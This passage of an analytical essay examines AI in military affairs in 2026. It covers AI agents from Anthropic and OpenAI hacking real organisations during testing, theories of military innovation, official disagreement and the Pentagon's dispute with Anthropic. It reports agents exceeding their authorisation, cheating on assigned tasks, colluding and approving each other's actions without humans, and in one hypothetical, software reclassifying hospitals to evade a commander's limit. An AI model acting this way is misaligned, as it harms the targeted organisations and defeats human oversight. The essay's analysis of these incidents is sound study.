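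People had a large part in all these incidents. The companies were testing the models' ability to hack and had reduced or removed the usual safeguards. Anthropic's models were wrongly told that they had no internet access, and their instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. Kok Tin Gan, who runs a cybersecurity company, gave an explanation that fits the tool view in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. He said that people who give an AI system a goal and let it decide how to get there shouldn't be surprised when it goes beyond what they intended.

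Some American politicians drew the opposite lesson. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and pointed to the break-in as an example. Under the bill, large developers would need a way to shut down their most powerful models if the government ordered it. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft was dated 13 July, before the public knew about the break-in, so the incident illustrated a view the two men already held. The bill would also require companies to report dangerous events, but only if they happened outside structured testing, so the reporting rule would apparently not have covered the incident they cited.

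### Can malfunction and agency be told apart?

Actions that nobody chose are not enough to support the view that AI is an actor. In October 1944 the American submarine *Tang* fired a torpedo that ran in a circle and sank the submarine. Nobody calls the torpedo an actor, because it was not pursuing the *Tang*. It would have followed the same curve if the submarine had been somewhere else.

One possible test for telling an agent from a broken machine is whether the system tries another route to the same end when something gets in its way. By that standard, the models behaved as agents. Anthropic's models worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run and looked for other approaches when one failed.

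But they were mostly pursuing a goal that people had given them. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they were doing. The OpenAI case is the closest in the 2026 record to agents pursuing a goal that no person chose. OpenAI says the main cause was agents trying to cheat on their assigned tasks, but agents that should have been working separately also shared findings and divided up the work. Some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and sought access that would be useful to the group. When an agent hesitated over whether an action was allowed, another agent could give it the go-ahead, with no person involved.

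Anthropic's changing diagnosis shows how hard the question is even for a company with the full record. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Its researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they were given, to see whether their behaviour changed.

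The three models responded differently. Mythos 5 carried on when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. It attacked much less often once there were clues that it had no authorisation. An unreleased research model stopped by itself in the original incident when it realised the systems were real, but it went on attacking in most of the reruns, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

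Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Those are words for faults in an agent's conduct, which nobody would use about a torpedo. But they are also faults that a manufacturer can try to remove. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and two newer models about 30 per cent. (The newer models always said first that they thought the situation was simulated, which it was, so the lower figure may not carry over to real systems.)

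The same incident can be a defect to the company that trained the model and look like a deliberate attack to the company it affected, so "malfunction" and "agency" are not mutually exclusive. The incidents count against the part of the tool view that says people choose what AI does, because people did not choose these courses of action. They do not count against the part that says people are responsible. People chose to run the tests, weaken the safeguards and leave the limits unstated, and they can fairly be held responsible for that, as an employer can for a reckless driver it sent out on the road.

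Between states, the question is harder to settle. Anthropic could rerun its models from the middle of an incident, but a government that finds an intruder in its air defence network has no such access to the other side's models. Jim Mattis, then the US defence secretary, faced a similar problem with human beings in February 2018. A column of fighters had attacked American-backed forces in Syria, and Moscow said that contractors, not Russian soldiers, had taken part. Mattis admitted that he didn't know who had given the order. But he doubted that 257 people had each decided on their own to cross a river and start shelling, according to the transcript of his remarks, the Department of War's *Press Gaggle by Secretary Mattis En Route to Washington, D.C.*

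That was a sensible inference about people, but it would be much weaker for AI agents, because OpenAI's agents mounted a joint attack that nobody had ordered. A government could therefore truthfully deny ordering an intrusion and not be believed, or order one and blame the software. Either could make a crisis worse, whether or not the software is "really" an agent.

### Does AI change the nature of war?

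On the same flight, a reporter asked Mattis whether AI might make war less human. Mattis had long treated war's nature as fixed. According to Small Wars Journal, he urged officers during the Iraq war to study history because people had been fighting for 5,000 years. Now he said he was "certainly questioning" his "original premise", and the remark made headlines such as C4ISRNET's *AI makes Mattis question fundamental beliefs about war* (2018).

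In his full answer, Mattis gave arguments on both sides. He called "unmanned" aircraft badly misnamed, since a drone may need more people than a crewed aeroplane, but said that machines that learn and adapt after their release are fundamentally different. He still expected that a human would always do something, even if only to "open the garage door and let them out". If war ever became fully automatic, with people only watching, he thought it would no longer serve a political purpose. He ended by saying he didn't have the answers yet.

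The British scholar Kenneth Payne went further that year in *Strategy, Evolution, and War*, which describes strategy as a set of conscious and unconscious habits that evolved in humans and their primate ancestors. Fear, anger and concern for reputation affect when people fight and when they back down. Machines have no such history, so Payne thinks letting them decide about violence would change war's psychological basis and therefore its nature. According to a review from Air University Press, he expects human-level AI to change how useful deterrence is and the balance between attack and defence.

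In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the journal *Survival*, Payne (2018) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. The bomb was enormously destructive, but people would decide whether to use it, so it remained subject to human psychology. AI could therefore be a deeper break with the past than the bomb, even if it destroyed much less.

The usual reply draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer whose book *On War* underlies most Western doctrine. Clausewitz held that war continues politics by other means. Fighting is therefore still war as he described it as long as people decide what it is for, even though machines may choose targets and plan campaigns. Mattis's remark about automatic pilot extends this argument to a case where people stop deciding, which would be some other kind of disaster and not a war.

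If fighting without a human purpose doesn't count as war, no technology could change war's nature, so that last step settles the argument by definition. The reply is more informative about who makes the decisions now. In Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, governments started the wars, set the aims and chose whether to negotiate. AI has also not removed violence, which British doctrine counts among war's constants. Nor has it removed uncertainty, since Goldfarb and Lindsay observe that staff struggle with the systems that should reduce it. On that evidence, the change Payne describes has not happened, but this doesn't refute Payne, who was writing about machines that make the decisions.

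His premise that machines lack human psychology has become harder to apply. Today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including memoirs of crises and books on deterrence, so they may reproduce human habits of strategy without having evolved them. It is unclear whether they would do so under pressure. A model can describe well a leader's fear of losing a city and still give that fear no weight when it picks an option. Simulated crises can reveal such patterns, although neither the model nor the people running the simulation face real stakes.

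The incidents of 2026 also complicate Mattis's picture of the garage. Anthropic's partner had left the door open by mistake, and at OpenAI the models found their own way out. No person decided on either attack, and neither was war, because no government wanted anything from it. Either could have contributed to a war if it had hit a nervous state's command network and that state's leaders had taken it for an enemy's first move. The fighting would have been as political and human as any other, though no human had intended the attack that helped cause it. Clausewitz's account allows for this, since he gave chance a large role in war.

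### A headquarters that nearly always says yes

At a hypothetical army headquarters in wartime, software proposes 400 actions a day and the staff approve 99 per cent of them. An officer signs every approval, and the army's lawyers are satisfied that humans are in control.

Someone who holds the tool view would first ask what the 400 actions are. Suppose 350 are supply runs and repairs, all approved, and 50 are strikes, of which the staff reject four. The approval rate is then 99 per cent overall but 92 per cent for strikes. Supply has good data and clear aims, so Goldfarb and Lindsay would let the machine handle it. Strikes need a person to weigh the possible harm to an ambulance against the value of hitting a launcher.

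Those who see AI as a tool would hold a person responsible if staff approved bad strikes, but that person may not be the officer who signed off. Kahn and colleagues note that when procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the cause lies with senior commanders, not with any individual's bias. They similarly think that Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept, and that early reports of operators having only seconds to check its suggestions were probably wrong.

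Better software won't by itself stop people from relying on it too much. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people over-rely on a consistently accurate system more often than on one whose accuracy varies, presumably because they stop checking. Rejecting more recommendations isn't necessarily safer. When the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly but the crew overrode it, according to Kahn and colleagues.

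On the environment view, the staff approve so much because the enemy's headquarters does the same. A commander who discussed every strike for an hour might lose the guns that were waiting for permission to fire. Telling the staff to be more careful would then achieve little. The commander would instead have to change the conditions they work under, for instance by moving the guns more often so that an hour's delay matters less. The commander should still check that the pressure is real, as Moltke apparently did not. The enemy would also have good reason to find out what the software looks for, because if the staff approve nearly everything, a few well-placed decoys could let the enemy choose what the headquarters attacks.

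On the view that AI is an actor, the main decision comes earlier, when the software picks 400 actions out of the thousands it could have proposed. Annett and Giordano (2026), at the US National Defense University, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that such systems already determine which data count and which options commanders see, which they call a "reconfiguration of agency". They still want responsibility to stay with the command. Their description of the software's influence is convincing, but software can have that influence without pursuing goals, just as a map determines which routes a general considers.

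Evidence that AI is an actor would have to be more like the incidents of July. Suppose the commander forbids strikes near hospitals, and over the next week the software classifies fewer and fewer buildings as hospitals, because its makers trained it to maximise the number of approved strikes. It would then be working around the commander's limit to pursue a goal the commander did not choose. A 99 per cent approval rate can't show whether this is happening, since the staff would be approving those strikes too.

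The commander could learn more by changing the aim for a day. She might tell the staff, but not the software, that protecting a certain town now matters more than destroying the enemy's artillery. If the staff are using their own judgment, they should reject many more strikes around the town. If they approve 396 again, they are no longer setting the aims, even though they still sign off on the strikes.

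## Why do officials with similar evidence disagree?

In May 2026 Paul Lyons called frontier models revolutionary, while Admiral Bradley said AI would change his forces' tools no more than the machine gun had. Both men worked for the Pentagon and could have asked for the same briefings. Their disagreement could stem partly from their jobs, the dates they had in mind, their services' interests, their knowledge of AI and their beliefs about rivals. Nobody appears to have measured how much each factor contributes, so the evidence comes mostly from comparing individuals and cases.

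### Jobs and dates

Lyons and Bradley could each be right about his own field. Lyons works on cyber policy, where software attacks other software. A failed attempt may cost a few dollars, and an AI model can try again within seconds. Bradley's troops carry their equipment through mud and into areas where signals are jammed. Their devices have to run on batteries without a link to a data centre, and a failure can kill someone.

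The 2026 survey of American practitioners by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues fits this explanation. Asked which national security functions could benefit most from AI, 78 per cent of respondents chose cybersecurity and defence capabilities. Only 34 per cent chose scientific and military innovation, the third most popular answer. The gap was smaller when respondents had to divide 100 points of funding among six combinations of AI with another technology. Software and cybersecurity got 22 points on average, while an even split would have given it about 17.

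Lyons and Bradley were also talking about different times. Bradley was describing systems already on the battlefield, whereas Hegseth's claim that AI will redefine military affairs is about the next decade, so Bradley could accept it without contradicting himself. Their jobs encourage them to think about different periods. A commander usually holds a post for two or three years and answers for what happens in it, while a planner choosing a submarine has to consider conditions in the 2050s.

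Differences in officials' jobs and time horizons explain much of their apparent disagreement, which is easy to check by asking both officials about the same use of AI in the same year. These differences don't explain everything, since Lyons and Katherine Sutton described AI very differently while working on the same subject in the same office.

### Budgets, careers and the fear of defeat

Service interests probably do more to explain which uses of AI officers favour than how much they think AI matters. An officer's service is a poorer guide to opinions of AI than it was to opinions of the battleship in 1921, because AI goes into equipment that every service already owns. An air force general can praise AI that flies beside a crewed jet and still object to AI that replaces the pilot.

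Political scientists have three main theories of why armed forces adopt new ways of fighting. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen argues that armed forces left to themselves rarely innovate, because they value their routines and their independence. They change when politicians fear defeat and intervene, often with help from a dissenting officer. In one of his cases, the British air staff wanted to give priority to bombers in 1937, but the minister Sir Thomas Inskip pushed for fighters, which, with the help of radar, won the Battle of Britain three years later.

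Posen's theory predicts that politicians will be more ambitious about AI than officers, and that frightened states will be the most ambitious. Hegseth and Bradley fit the first prediction, while Ukraine fits the second, as do the Finnish officers who thought restraint would only help the adversary. Knighton does not fit the first well, since he is an officer trying to hurry his own organisation.

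In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Rosen disputes Posen's account. He points out that British airmen had been working on air defence long before Inskip intervened. He argues that peacetime innovation depends on respected senior officers who create a promotion path for younger ones. Admiral William Moffett, the first head of the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, did this for naval aviation. A 1926 law reserved command of aircraft carriers for officers with aviation qualifications, so a young officer could choose flying and still hope to become an admiral.

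According to Rosen's theory, AI's supporters will gain influence only as fast as armed forces promote them. The US Army opened a career field for AI officers in December 2025. A captain who joined it at the start might become a general in the mid-2040s. Until then, most of the senior officials judging AI will have made their careers in other fields.

Horowitz set out a third theory, adoption capacity, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Adopting an innovation takes money and organisational change, and forces differ in their capacity for each. Change is easier for forces that experiment a lot, define their main task broadly and are fairly young. An expensive innovation that requires little organisational change suits rich, established powers, while a cheap one that requires a new organisation suits newcomers. Horowitz also applied the theory to suicide bombing, which cost little but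 which older groups such as the IRA did not adopt.

If he is right, officials can disagree about AI because they are judging different organisations. The practitioners' comments on military adoption support this. In roughly a quarter of the answers about obstacles, respondents blamed slow procurement, and many respondents thought badly organised data was the real bottleneck. One wrote that "whichever military has the highest learning rate will outperform others," even if its AI is slightly worse. An official's forecast of what AI will do for a force therefore depends partly on their view of that force.

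All three theories are about what armed forces adopt, which can differ from what officials believe, since an officer who thinks AI is vital can still lose a dispute over the budget. Horowitz's theory fits the record on AI best because it explains why forces adopted software for sorting intelligence before systems that would need new units. But it is also the easiest to make fit in hindsight, since an analyst may call an organisation flexible simply because it adopted the technology.

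### What officials know, and who tells them

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents to describe the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. Nearly all who commented on pace thought the community was underestimating it. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Another respondent said that leaders overestimated what models could do now and in the near future, and underestimated how hard it was to fit them into military equipment. A third respondent said the community was making both kinds of error at once.

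These complaints are compatible, because what a model can do today, how fast models are improving and how long it takes to install one in a tank are separate questions. An official can overestimate what models can do today while underestimating how fast they are improving, and calling that official an enthusiast or a sceptic obscures the difference.

Respondents also complained of a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials", which left the government depending on companies whose claims it couldn't check. Officials who can't test a model have to decide whom to believe, and two who trust different advisers can disagree sharply even though neither has examined any evidence. This explanation is plausible, but many of the people offering it are technology specialists, who would benefit if the government valued their expertise more.

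In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Panter argues that officials also get poor advice from both extremes. Some companies have marketed language models as ready to replace human intelligence analysts, although the models still invent facts and need large amounts of clean data that the Pentagon often lacks. Some critics have been too pessimistic. Several studies found that unmodified models escalated unpredictably in simulated crises, often to nuclear war, but Panter found in a counter-study that an instruction as simple as "be cautious" made the models escalate much less.

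That result weakens the claim that language models are inherently aggressive. Using them still carries a risk, because if one phrase can make a model less aggressive, another can presumably make it more aggressive, and a staff officer under pressure may not choose the words carefully. Panter wants the Pentagon to introduce AI in phases, train senior officials and build its own team to test vendors' claims.

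Calls for training go back to at least 2020, when War on the Rocks' *The AI Literacy Gap Hobbling American Officialdom* argued that officials had to learn the basics of AI as earlier generations had learned about electricity and combustion engines. But Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, found that a little knowledge can lead people to rely on AI too much. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course could therefore make some sceptical officials trust AI more without improving their judgment.

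Officials' views also depend on whether they use AI at home, because government systems can be much worse. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an anonymous US official said that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer did the work of four hours on government systems. The official couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, or connect it to an inbox. A colleague who had only used the government version might sincerely report that AI helps only a little.

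This is one person's estimate about office work. It may still explain some disagreements about AI in headquarters, where most of the work is office work. It explains much less about combat, because using a chatbot doesn't show officials how well a drone works under jamming.

### Secrets and rivals

Some officials have seen results that others haven't. According to *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026), the NSA first used Mythos on its own systems, then used it to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's, and by June was exploring its use in attacks. Few people know how well any of this worked. Those who do may have good reasons for opinions that sound extreme, but they can't give those reasons in public.

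Outsiders can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from secret evidence. But officials with access to such evidence can still disagree, as the conflicting accounts of General Rudd's remarks on Mythos showed. Secrecy can also protect a bad argument, because when an official says "if you had seen what I have seen", outsiders can't check the evidence.

Beliefs about rivals have a clearer effect, but they can lead officials to opposite conclusions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite Stanford University's AI Index, which put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at about 3 points in 2026, down from 17 in 2023. One official may conclude that the United States has to hurry before China overtakes it, while another may conclude that leads in AI never last, so there is little point in racing for one. Both accept the figures but disagree about whether a short lead could be decisive.

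### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security. At the same time, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using the company's best model. The two appeared to disagree about how much the technology mattered.

The Pentagon had used Claude in military operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's account of how the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January Hegseth told his department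 to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February to 3 March | Trump and Hegseth label the company a supply-chain risk and order federal agencies to stop using its products |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders its own offices to remove the products within 180 days |
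| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin, in California, rules for Anthropic at an early stage |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a second, parallel label |
| April | Reporters learn that the NSA is using Mythos |
| 27 August | Lin strikes down the first label |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the second label by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

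There were two court cases because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In one, Judge Lin began her final ruling by calling the evidence behind the government's actions "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She called the supply chain risk label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In the other, the appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work the military needed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

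The second label is still in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Writing in late November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case, based on three earlier cases in which it had reversed rulings in the government's favour.

All of this is consistent with the Pentagon valuing Claude highly. The order of 8 April says that Anthropic's refusal prompted the label. Officials would have had little reason to fight for unrestricted use of a model they considered unimportant, or to fear sabotage of a tool that nobody relied on. The same order describes what the Pentagon was buying as "vital AI technology", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy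 Institute, which sided with the Pentagon, called Anthropic a "mission-critical" supplier in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026).

The Pentagon's conduct also supports this. The war on Iran began the day after the first label, and American forces fought it with Claude connected to Maven. The 180-day period for removal ended on 2 September. On 10 September, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, and that Maven had switched months earlier. He said soldiers preferred the newer ChatGPT models. As a party to the dispute he had reason to say so, but he was comparing frontier models with each other and was not considering doing without them. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

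The NSA's choice can also be explained without a different view of AI. In April Mythos was the best-known tool for finding flaws in software, and an agency that guards classified networks had much to lose by waiting for a rival product. The officials in this dispute disagreed about Anthropic rather than about AI. Axios reported that some defence officials thought the company had proved the military couldn't count on it when needed, which Anthropic denied, while others in the administration just wanted the fight to end so they could use its tools. In September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said "We trust Anthropic", and the next day Michael announced that the label still applied (Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

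Nearly all the American practitioners expected AI to help the armed forces, but they also split almost evenly on whether to ban the two uses that Anthropic had ruled out. A small majority wanted to ban autonomous lethal systems, and 52 per cent wanted to ban the use of AI in mass surveillance. These figures don't measure how many would have backed the company, because someone can favour a ban and still think that Congress, not a supplier, should impose it.

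### Facts, interests or values?

A disagreement about facts should shrink as officials gather evidence. Before a trial, each official can write down which result would change their mind. If Lyons and Bradley agreed that AI would matter greatly to special forces once a drone could find its target through heavy jamming in nine out of ten flights, tests could settle much of their argument. An official who can't name any such result, or who asks for a harder test each time the system passes, probably holds the opinion for some other reason.

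Interests are harder to detect because people rarely admit to them and may not notice them. One sign is that someone's opinion of AI changes when they change jobs, though they have learned nothing new about it. Statements that go against the speaker's interests, like Knighton's admissions, deserve more trust than those that help to win funds. Retired officers no longer have a budget to defend, though many advise companies that sell to the Pentagon. A ministry could also collect confidential forecasts from officials, score them years later and check whether officials whose programmes stood to gain had been consistently too optimistic.

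Officials who accept the same facts can still disagree because their values differ. To separate beliefs about the facts from values, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how likely an AI catastrophe was and, separately, how much risk of one society should accept in return for leadership in AI. Thirty-five per cent of respondents set the limit below 1 per cent, while 12 per cent would accept a risk of 20 per cent or more. Two officials who both put the risk at 3 per cent could therefore disagree about whether to go ahead, and no experiment on AI would resolve their disagreement.

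Swapping officials' risk estimates can show whether they disagree about the facts or about how much risk is worth taking. Suppose one official puts the risk at 3 per cent, accepts no more than 1 per cent and wants to stop, while a colleague puts it at 0.5 per cent and wants to continue. If each would change their recommendation if the other's estimate were correct, they disagree about the facts. If the colleague would continue even at 3 per cent, they also disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

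The same approach applies to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Suppose Anthropic had offered a fixed copy of Claude that ran on the Pentagon's own computers and that the company could never alter or switch off, but had kept its two restrictions in the contract. If the Pentagon would have accepted, the dispute was about whether the supplier was reliable, and if it would have refused, the dispute was about who decides how the military uses AI. The dates suggest it would have refused, since Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" clause in January, weeks before he formally declared the company a risk.
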